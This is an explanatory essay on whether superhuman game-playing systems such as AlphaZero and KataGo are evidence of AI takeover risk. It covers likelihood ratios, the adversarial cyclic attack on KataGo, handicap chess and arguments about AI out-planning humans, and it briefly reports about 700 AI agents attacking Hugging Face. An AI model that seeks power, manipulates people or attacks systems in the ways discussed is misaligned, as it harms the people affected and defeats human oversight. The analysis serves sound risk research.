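# Whether superhuman narrow performance is evidence about dangerous general agency

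## The inference from winning games to taking over, and how to weigh evidence for it

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and later programs surpassed the best players of Go, shogi (Japanese chess) and poker. Each is a narrow system, meaning an AI system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Each has shown superhuman performance, meaning better results than those of the best humans on a stated task under stated conditions. Since 1997, a number of researchers have also come to worry about takeover, in which an AI system or group of systems permanently gains control over humanity. Some people see the game results as early signs of that danger, and others think they are irrelevant to it. Much of the disagreement is about which claim the results are supposed to support and how strongly they support it.

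A system can be very strong at a game without being dangerous, and a weaker player can be more dangerous. A chess engine that no human can beat will run on an ordinary laptop, where it takes in a position, outputs a move and does nothing else. General-purpose language models play far worse. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several models play 32 games each against engines and estimated their ratings on the scale of Lichess, an online chess site. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. The median grandmaster on the site is rated 2730 and, by the usual rating formula, would score about 98 points in 100 games against GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet language models can also write software and operate computers. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent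 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The experiments that led to the attack used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

Chess skill is a poor guide to general ability, even among language models. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models from five companies play one another, with 40 games per pair. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 236, on a scale that puts the weakest model at zero. With that gap, the rating formula predicts that Opus would score about one point in 500 games. It is hard to believe that the two models' abilities outside chess differed by anything like that much. Bhaskar and colleagues built a model that reached 2697, well above the frontier models, by joining a small language model to a network that already played chess. The combined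 model has about a thousandth as many parameters as the models it beat.

### How a program of the AlphaZero type learns to win

AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a good case because its design is simple and its results were very strong. It combines a neural network, a tree search and a self-play training loop (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

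The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. It takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move, written p, and a number v, which is a forecast of the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

On its own, the network supplies a quick guess at a good move. Tree search improves on that guess by exploring possible sequences of future moves and rating where they lead. The program runs through many continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, moves that led to good positions in earlier run-throughs, and moves it has not yet tried much. At the end of each run-through, the network rates the position reached, and that rating counts for or against every move that led there. After many run-throughs, the program has concentrated on a few moves, and it plays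 one of them. The search is selective. AlphaZero looked at about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine.

In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero began with random parameters and so with random moves. It played both sides of each game, and at the end the rules supplied a result z: a win, a loss or a draw. Training then changed the parameters in two ways. It moved the forecast v towards the actual result z, and it moved the network's probabilities p towards π, the shares of attention that the search had given to each move. In symbols, training reduces the quantity

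(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the parameters and the last term discourages large ones. The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the bare network does. Training teaches the network to find those moves without searching, and the next search then starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish at chess after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, later reported that it won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. Full training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

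Two design details matter a good deal for what one can infer from those scores. The network takes in only a position and outputs only move probabilities and a forecast of the game's outcome. DeepMind also trained a separate instance for each game, so although the same algorithm can learn chess, shogi or Go, the instance that learned chess plays only chess.

### The chain from a score to a takeover

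People who move from a result like this to a fear of takeover seldom spell out the steps. Written in full, the inference runs roughly as follows:

1. The system is superhuman at a task.
2. Therefore it is highly capable in general.
3. Therefore it is goal-directed.
4. Therefore it is aware of its situation.
5. Therefore it is likely to seek power.
6. Therefore it would be able to take it.

This section relies mainly on four concepts. Capability is how hard a task a system can succeed at under a stated test. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do, including tasks it was not prepared for. Goal-directedness is how consistently its behaviour steers towards some outcome despite changed conditions and obstacles. Situational awareness is its knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. A system would have dangerous general agency if it combined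 all four in a way that let it seek and gain power over people against their wishes.

Step 2 conflates two of these notions, since "highly capable in general" is a claim about both capability and generality. Computers have outdone people at arithmetic for decades, but nobody infers from this that a calculator could run a company. DeepMind acknowledged in its 2018 announcement of AlphaZero that systems with one highly developed skill were "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

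Writers on AI agents distinguish these notions, but not all in the same way. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate systems separately for autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much effect a system can have on its environment), goal complexity and generality. They rate AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as having a single goal and the lowest of their five proposed levels of generality. An earlier, influential scheme by Morris and colleagues had only two categories, "narrow" and "general", according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

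The more careful arguments for worrying about AI do not infer a takeover from winning games. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that meet three conditions, each of which must be established separately. Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world (agentic planning). That model covers what would follow from gaining or losing power over people (strategic awareness). *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

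Carlsmith applies these tests to game programs. AlphaGo and AlphaZero count as agentic planners, because they choose moves by modelling where the moves lead. But AlphaGo fails the test of strategic awareness, since its models "are limited to the Go board", and board games are not on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power. So a program can be superhuman at a game, and even plan, without having strategic awareness or being skilled at tasks that bring power.

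People also disagree about whether planning of this sort is goal-directed in the worrying sense. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a spectrum from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. One can imagine a system made of a huge number of "if X then Y" reflexes that reliably tidies a house but never looks for a new way to get houses tidied. A system that reliably succeeds at a task could therefore fall at many points on that spectrum.

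Doubts about separate steps also compound. For illustration, if each of the five "therefores" had an 80% probability of holding given the one before, the whole chain would hold about 33% of the time. At 50% each, it would hold about 3% of the time. Carlsmith multiplied conditional probabilities in this way for a different chain of six premises and estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. But his calculation starts from the prospect of capable, planning and strategically aware systems, so a victory at Go is only marginally relevant to it.

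### Three hypotheses that one result might support

"AlphaZero is evidence of danger" can mean at least three different things:

- **(a)** This very system is dangerous.
- **(b)** The method behind it will yield general agents, which could be dangerous.
- **(c)** Dangerous agents are nearer in time than people had thought.

The chain of six steps is an argument for (a), but most serious uses of game results have been closer to (b) or (c). Carlsmith mentions game-playing once in passing, alongside calculation and image recognition, as a reason to think that artificial systems could come to reason much better than humans do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists superhuman results in chess, Go and shogi to support the claim that AI need not stop at the human level. It also notes that many of these systems seem to work quite differently from human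 thinkers, which limits the comparison. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" but counts its successor as evidence about how quickly machines can gain in ability. None of these writers claims that the Go program itself could harm anyone.

Much confusion about (a) and (b) comes from the word "general". Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between general and narrow AI mixes up the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. AlphaZero's algorithm, for example, is a fairly general learner of board games, but each trained instance is extremely narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), credits the algorithm as the first to be "general *and* strong". That generality bears on (b), but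 (a) depends on what the trained instance can do.

Either of hypotheses (b) and (c) can also be true without the other. Self-play might not lead to general agents, yet a famous victory might attract money and chips that bring such agents closer by another route. Or self-play might be an important ingredient, but its success at Go bears on (c) mainly to the extent that it surprised someone. If well-informed people expected that success when it came, they should not change their forecasts.

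### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how far an observation should move an opinion. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To apply it, one converts the starting probability of the hypothesis into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

An illustrative starting probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 changes the odds to 1.1 to 9, which is a probability of 1.1/10.1, or 10.9%. With a ratio of 2, the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. With a ratio of 10, they become 10 to 9, or 53%. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 10%, however striking the observation, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

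The likelihood ratio compares how probable it is that a machine capable of takeover would be good at Go with how probable it is that a harmless machine would be. Arguments about AI often leave out one of these probabilities. A machine capable of takeover would very probably be good at Go if it tried to be, but harmless machines have also routinely been good at it since 2016.

### Screening off

The size of the likelihood ratio depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose, again only for illustration, that there are 100 unidentified programs, of which 10 are dangerous general agents and 90 are harmless. Eight of the dangerous programs and 18 of the harmless ones can beat any human at Go. Someone picks a program at random, and it beats a Go champion. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, and the probability that the program is dangerous rises from 10% to 31% (8 out of 26).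 For an observer who knows nothing else about the program, the win is nontrivial evidence for (a).

The observer now reads in the program's documentation that its network accepts only Go positions, outputs only Go moves and a forecast of the result, and learned only from games against itself. The probability of danger falls to almost nothing, whether the program plays well or badly, because strength among such programs depends on things such as hours of training, which have no bearing on whether the program could act outside the game. For example, AlphaZero's chess instance was weaker than Stockfish three hours into training and stronger soon after four, but its inputs and outputs stayed the same, so the improvement was no reason to fear it more.

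This is a case of screening off, in which one fact, once known, leaves a second fact with nothing more to say about a hypothesis. The term is Hans Reichenbach's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* defines it as conditional independence: given the screening fact, the other two things no longer carry information about each other. An Alignment Forum entry, *screening off evidence*, has the version for evidence. If B is already known, C adds nothing about A when

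P(A | B and C) = P(A | B)

Here A is "this system is dangerous", B is "its training and its outputs were confined to Go" and C is "it is superhuman at Go". The entry's example is expert opinion. Experts' belief in a claim is a reason to believe it, but if they believe it only because of certain arguments, someone who has studied those arguments gets no further support from the experts' agreement.

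The experts in the example may have access to the truth that doesn't depend on the arguments, and a Go program's strength could likewise be indirect evidence. If a program played far better than its stated training could explain, one possible reason is that the description of its training was false and it had undisclosed resources, which would be worth investigating. The strength of a Go-only program is therefore nearly, but not entirely, uninformative about (a).

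For hypothesis (b), by contrast, knowing that AlphaZero learned from self-play alone does not screen off its success, because the self-play is what makes the success informative. A single algorithm is more likely to master three games from their rules if self-play is a broadly useful way to create ability than if game programs can only become strong through years of hand-tuning for each game. The likelihood ratio for (b) is therefore above 1, though it is hard to say how far above. Chess, shogi and Go all have exact rules, hide nothing from the players and allow a computer to play millions of practice games, so a method could do well at all three and still fail where those conditions do not hold. One can reasonably argue for 1.1, 2 or something higher, and people did argue about it when AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, appeared. Hypothesis (c) stays open for a similar reason,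 since the contents of a program's training do not tell us whether its success came earlier than forecasters expected.

The strongest program is therefore not necessarily the most informative. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 on an engine rating list in April 2026, and Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero, was rated 3444. (The list uses a different scale from Lichess.) Stockfish now uses a neural network to judge positions, but its core is still largely the search of older conventional engines, so Leela is more informative about (b) even though it is weaker.

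### Some evidence and strong evidence

In the technical sense, anything with a likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence, but in ordinary speech "there is evidence that X" suggests that X has become fairly likely. Much of the disagreement over game results seems to come from confusing the two senses. One person points out, correctly, that a superhuman Go program is some evidence for (b). Another hears a claim that general agents are coming and replies that the program is no evidence at all. If asked, both might accept a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which would raise a probability of 10% to 10.9%.

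Likelihood ratios from several observations can be multiplied together only if each observation adds information that the others don't contain. Ten such observations with a ratio of 1.1 each would multiply to about 2.6, enough to raise a probability from 10% to 22%. Ten more board games mastered through self-play would have much less effect. Anyone who has seen the same algorithm learn chess, shogi and Go will expect it to learn the next game of that kind, so that game has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A success where practice games are hard to generate in large numbers, or where the rules are unknown, would be less expected and would count for more.

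One way to test the claim that a superhuman score is strong evidence for (a) is to consider systems that fail to win. If winning raises the probability that a system is dangerous, failing to win must lower it, because the starting probability is an average of the probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the sealed room, 74 of the 100 programs cannot beat the best humans, and only 2 of those 74 are dangerous, so a defeat lowers the probability from 10% to under 3%. If the game were chess instead of Go, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 2071, would be among the programs that cannot beat the best humans. Hardly anyone would feel safer about a model after learning its chess rating, and they would be right, because they already know that it can write code and that developers give it tools and let it act, which is far stronger evidence about the danger than its chess.

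## Capability: what a superhuman score measures and whether it carries over to power in the world

To measure capability, one needs some way of saying how hard a task is. In chess and Go the difficulty comes from the opponent, and the usual measure is the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player beats rated opponents and falls when they win. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should take, on average, this share of the points:

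1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore predicts about 91 points in 100 games.

A rating is an average over the opponents a program happened to meet, on particular hardware and at a particular time limit. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program and a relative of AlphaZero, plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players when it uses its network without any search. With 4,096 run-throughs of its search before each move, it is much stronger than any human. KataGo is therefore superhuman only at some settings. Ratings also don't show where a program goes wrong or how far it is from perfect play. Stockfish's developers report that version 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 rating points on version 17. By the Elo formula, that means a score of about 57 out of 100 in games between the two, but it doesn't measure how much version 18 could still improve.

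A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, and it has the same limits. A model that scores 95% on a hundred questions might have missed the five hardest or five that a child could answer.

The rating formula also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more easily. This assumption works well enough among strong human players, but it failed badly for KataGo.

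### Beating KataGo without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses instead of by playing better Go. The adversary learned in much the same way as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the parameters. It started with random moves and played weak early versions of KataGo before strong later ones, because it would have learned little from losing every game.

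The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the adversary. After the team stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then capture the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 run-throughs a move. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million run-throughs a move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer. For most of a typical game, KataGo's forecast put its own chance of winning above 99%, and the forecast often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Training the adversary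 took about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

The adversary plays Go badly and human amateurs beat it, even though it wins 97% of its games against KataGo. The rating formula would place a program with that record about 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have repeated the attack against several other strong Go programs, so the fault is not unique to KataGo.

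### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first) from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. New versions of KataGo soon beat the original adversary nearly every time. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against one of these versions, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 run-throughs.

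Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, in versions of KataGo that had practised on such positions for more than twice as long. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness. The table gives some of the results, with one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by FAR.AI, the nonprofit where most of the team worked.

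| Version of KataGo | Attack | Run-throughs per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, practice on attack positions | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, practice on attack positions | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, practice on attack positions | same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more such practice | new cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
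| After nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | new cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, though they made attacks take more computing or work less reliably. Defending against a fixed attack took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. But a slightly different ring of stones, which a human would handle just as easily, could defeat the repaired program again. The new attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing used to train its victim, although more search could stop it, as the 4% in the next row shows.

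Wu argues in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the problem is how rarely rings of stones appear in self-play. Fights between ordinary groups of stones can take an enormous number of forms, and self-play covers them reasonably well. Fights around a ring can take about as many forms, but self-play covers few of them, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. Any one attacker finds only one or two of the resulting weaknesses. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, depends on a rule against repeating earlier positions. That rule changes the right move so rarely that the network seems not to have learned when it matters.

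It is unclear how vulnerable KataGo is now. Its training site announced in July 2026 that the program supports transformer networks stronger than all its earlier networks, and no attack on them seems to have been published. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was weaker, reaching the level of top humans only with tens of thousands of run-throughs. Still, its failure is some reason to doubt that switching to transformers has fixed the vulnerability.

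### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

Chess engines have blind spots as well, and the best known involve fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer pieces sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break. An engine that counts material and searches ahead scores such a position as a large advantage for the stronger side, because nothing in its search immediately contradicts the count. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress from a lost position and drew. Stockfish scored the position at +7 in its own favour after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves.

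*Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a set of such problem positions. In one of them, Black can postpone checkmate in many ways, and most engines get stuck calculating the delays, while a person can see that none of them helps. Other positions just take an engine longer to solve. The computer-generated puzzles in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) often take Stockfish a long time, probably because the boards are crowded and there are many lines to examine.

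Mistakes that no human can see are harder to find. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for them by comparing a chess engine's scores for two positions that should have the same value. If the scores differ greatly, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. The method found failures in Leela.

Some of these faults diminish in later versions. The Stockfish developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions did. Stockfish's fault has also been less serious than KataGo's. Stockfish occasionally loses half a point against another top engine because of a fortress, whereas the cyclic attack let a human beat a superhuman program nearly every time.

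### Why blind spots are limited comfort

A system can dominate without being flawless. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its cyclic flaw until they trained a program to look for flaws about three years later, and people kept losing to KataGo in the meantime.

Whether such a weakness would help people against a dangerous AI system depends on how freely they can search for it. Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo that never changed, could play it as often as they liked, and lost nothing when early attempts failed. A developer testing a new model before release is in much the same position, or a better one, because the developer also has the model's parameters. People facing a system that had already escaped their control probably would not have these advantages.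 They might get only one attempt, against a system that could detect the attack and adapt. (Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack as a direction for future work on Go.) But the cyclic attack also worked on programs the adversary had never played, so people might be able to practise on a similar system that they controlled.

The KataGo results show that a system can be better than any human on average and still be unreliable in some positions. They are much weaker evidence that a superhuman system would lose a conflict with people.

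### Skill against resources

Players in a board game start out equal, but people and an AI system in a conflict would not. People who expect a superintelligent system to win any such conflict sometimes compare humanity to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where we can predict that the amateur will lose without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make. A chess amateur tested a version of this comparison by playing Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed.

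The amateur had an estimated rating of about 1100 on the scale of the international chess federation, against about 3550 for the engine. On equal terms the formula gives the amateur one chance in 1.3 million, and even that is likely to be generous, because nobody has checked the formula at such distances. The handicaps changed the odds a great deal:

| Pieces removed from Stockfish | Amateur's advantage in material | Amateur's win rate |
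|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| Queen | 30% | about 90% |

Material is counted in the usual way, with a queen worth nine pawns, a rook five and a bishop or knight three. With an extra queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Each even exchange makes the extra queen a larger share of the remaining material and leaves the engine fewer pieces to set traps with. The extra rook helped much less than the two bishops, although the difference in material is only one pawn. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so the amateur had to get through the opening on roughly equal terms and seldom did. The amateur first won with the extra rook after about 50 games.

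The experiment refutes the claim that enough skill beats any advantage in resources. It also suggests that a small increase in that advantage can sharply change the outcome, since the amateur had even chances with an advantage of two bishops but was nearly certain to win with an advantage of a queen. Resources are worth more to people who know how to use them. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to players near international master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

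The measurement is weak because one person played a small number of games and reported approximate win rates. Stockfish was probably also the wrong engine. It looks for moves that hold up against the best replies, whereas a strong human giving a handicap sets traps that their particular opponent is likely to fall into. An engine trained for handicap games would presumably have done better, and the amateur would have needed more material.

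Chess scores do not carry over to power in the world. In chess, both players see the whole board, and neither can recruit the other's pieces, invent a new one or hide a move. Being able to do these things would favour the more capable side. But an AI system discovered early might be much worse off than a chess player without a queen, because it would depend on people for its electricity and computers. Nobody knows what advantage over an AI system would be equivalent to a queen, or whether people would notice in time to use it.

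A match in July 2026 between Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, and the AI engine KataGo gives a comparison at a much higher level. *PC Gamer* reported it under the headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The headline leaves out the conditions, which the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 describes in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin began each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game and won the next by four and a half points. In the game he won, he tried from the opening to minimize fighting and protect his lead.

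Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo, describes a similar trade-off in Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go*. Lee lost to AI programs even with two extra stones, and "barely" won when the program had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time. So in ordinary play, the best human needs a modest head start and much more time. Pelrine, using the cyclic attack, could beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones. Knowing about one flaw made far more difference than the gap in skill between Pelrine and Shin.

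### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that chess gives a misleading picture of how much raw ability is worth. They accept that AI systems will surpass people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science, but they doubt that these systems will have the overwhelming advantage in long-range strategy that they think a takeover would require.

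Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. A chess player can sacrifice a queen for a win many moves later because the rules fix what each move does. The results of a political or business decision depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict, and prediction errors grow with time. They compare this to weather forecasting. An advanced forecast is much better than a simple one over a few days, but further ahead both become little better than the seasonal average, and extra computing power no longer helps. If strategy works the same way, a more intelligent planner should have a large advantage over short periods that shrinks over longer ones.

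One argument that information-processing skill is not the key to leading large organisations uses Swedish men's cognitive scores from army entrance tests. If it were the key, the argument goes, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors average about 1.2, yet earn a third as much as these executives.

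Suppose a system is trained with a reward that comes only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action has some chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward then falls exponentially with the length of the series. With a 1% risk at each step, a run of 100 steps avoids every dead end 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps does so about four times in 100,000. AlphaZero could return to any position and try again, but nobody can do that with a company or a war.

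Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI system with long-term aims would be competing against people equipped with AI tools that have only short-term aims, such as finding security holes in software. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and they expect the AI-run firm to have little advantage, if any. They suggest that people may also be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system and use them separately, much as Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas from AlphaZero.

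The Swedish figures are weaker evidence than they look. Executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest firms listed to 0.85 in the largest, as one would expect if ability did matter. Differences between people are also weak evidence about a system that might exceed all of them by more than they differ from one another.

The division of jobs is also doubtful. A reader of the essay objected that science depends on long research programmes. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture in topology long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. The reader also thought that many executives and politicians plan only as far as the next quarter or election. If so, abilities that Barak and Edelman class as short-term may be closer to strategy than they allow.

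A more serious objection is that an AI system could carry out a long campaign without a long forecast. Nobody can predict the wind over the Atlantic a month ahead, but in a month-long race the crew with better two-day forecasts would still probably win, because it could change course every day and its small gains would add up. Similarly, an AI system that did a little better than its rivals each week and kept revising its plans could gain a great deal of power without predicting how. Another reader made a related complaint about the claim in the essay's title that AI won't win by three-dimensional chess. A system would need only one strategy that gave it a large advantage, so defending the claim would require ruling out every such strategy.

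Barak and Edelman could reply that the human crew would have the two-day forecasts as well. The disagreement seems to be about whether it would. If people have short-term AI tools about as good as their opponent's, and those tools reliably do what people want, the argument gives good reason to expect a contest instead of a rout. If the best tools are themselves the problem, or if one system is far ahead of the rest, chaos alone would not protect anyone.

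### Watching for the abilities that bring power

Whichever side is right about chaos, a system's overall level of ability is the wrong thing to watch. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes looking instead for "strategically superhuman" agents, which would be better than the best groups of humans at taking strategic action in the real world. The skills it lists are those of leading executives, officers and politicians:

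- modelling and predicting the world, and people above all;
- persuading, manipulating, delegating and building coalitions;
- planning and gathering resources over years, and changing the plan when circumstances change.

An agent could have these abilities and still be worse than people at many other things. Being unable to physically solve a Rubik's cube would not matter, since it could pay or persuade someone to do it. The post argues that AI agents will not pose existential risks before they match humans at strategy. "Artificial general intelligence" would then be a poor warning sign, because a system could become dangerous before it met most definitions of the term.

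The list overlaps with Carlsmith's tasks that bring real power, but Carlsmith also includes hacking and scientific research. It seems right to include those, since an agent that could break into banks would have less need to persuade people. Board games test only a small part of these abilities, even if the score is perfect. A Go program plans against a rival, but it has only one, whose interests are exactly opposed to its own and whose every move is visible, so it has nobody to persuade and no alliance to form.

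The author admits that the new threshold is about as vague as the ones it would replace. It also rises as better AI tools make "the best groups of humans" more capable, and one commenter suggested that people might stay ahead indefinitely as a result. The author accepted that this was possible but did not rely on it, since an AI system could use most of the same tools.

Another commenter pointed out that a clever agent on a laptop with no money threatens nobody. The author replied that such an agent would not be strategically superhuman, because the definition counts an agent's resources and situation. That makes sense for judging danger, but it is awkward as a measure of capability, because ten billion dollars would move a model across the threshold without any change to the model. Evaluators would do better to test each skill separately and state what resources the system had in each test.

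Some of the skills are much easier to test than others. Evaluators can check whether a hacking attempt got into a computer, and they can repeat the test as often as they like. They can measure persuasion by comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation, although Barak and Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much here. Planning over years among rivals is the hardest to measure. A realistic test would take years, and a faster one would have to simulate how people and institutions react, which Barak and Edelman think nobody can predict.

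## Generality: how to tell a broad system from a strong one

In the early decades of AI research, many people expected that a machine able to play championship chess would be broadly intelligent. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has far too many possible games to check them all, so strong human players rely on judgment, planning and experience, which they also use in the rest of life. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry.

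Deep Blue had 480 chips built for chess. It examined more than 100 million positions a second and scored them on about 8,000 features, but it could do nothing except play chess. When it first won a game against Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

In terms of likelihood ratios, the mistake was to assume that a machine without general intelligence had almost no chance of winning. Every strong player until then had been a person, and people have to use general abilities to learn chess. A fast enough machine could win by examining far more positions than a person can. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, complained in 1997 that competition had spoiled chess as a subject for research. If geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, he wrote, "mainly we would have very fast fruit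 flies".

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the wider mistake the first-step fallacy in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). People commit it when they assume that AI research is on a continuous path to full intelligence, so that any success counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

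Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. Mitchell argues that enthusiasts overlooked the obstacle of common sense in each case.

The monkey example shows that a success can lead nowhere, but it doesn't help predict which successes will. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose 41 feet, which is lower than many trees. Liquid-fuelled rockets took people to the moon 43 years later. GPT-3 now looks more like Goddard's rocket than the monkey, because its successors write software and can learn unfamiliar games.

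Between 1997 and 2023, machines beat champions at Othello, chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go, poker, the racing game *Gran Turismo* and drone racing. None of the seven winning systems was general. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate a base rate from a small sample, adds one imaginary general winner and one imaginary narrow winner to the record. It gives a probability of 1 in 9 that the next winner of this kind will be general.

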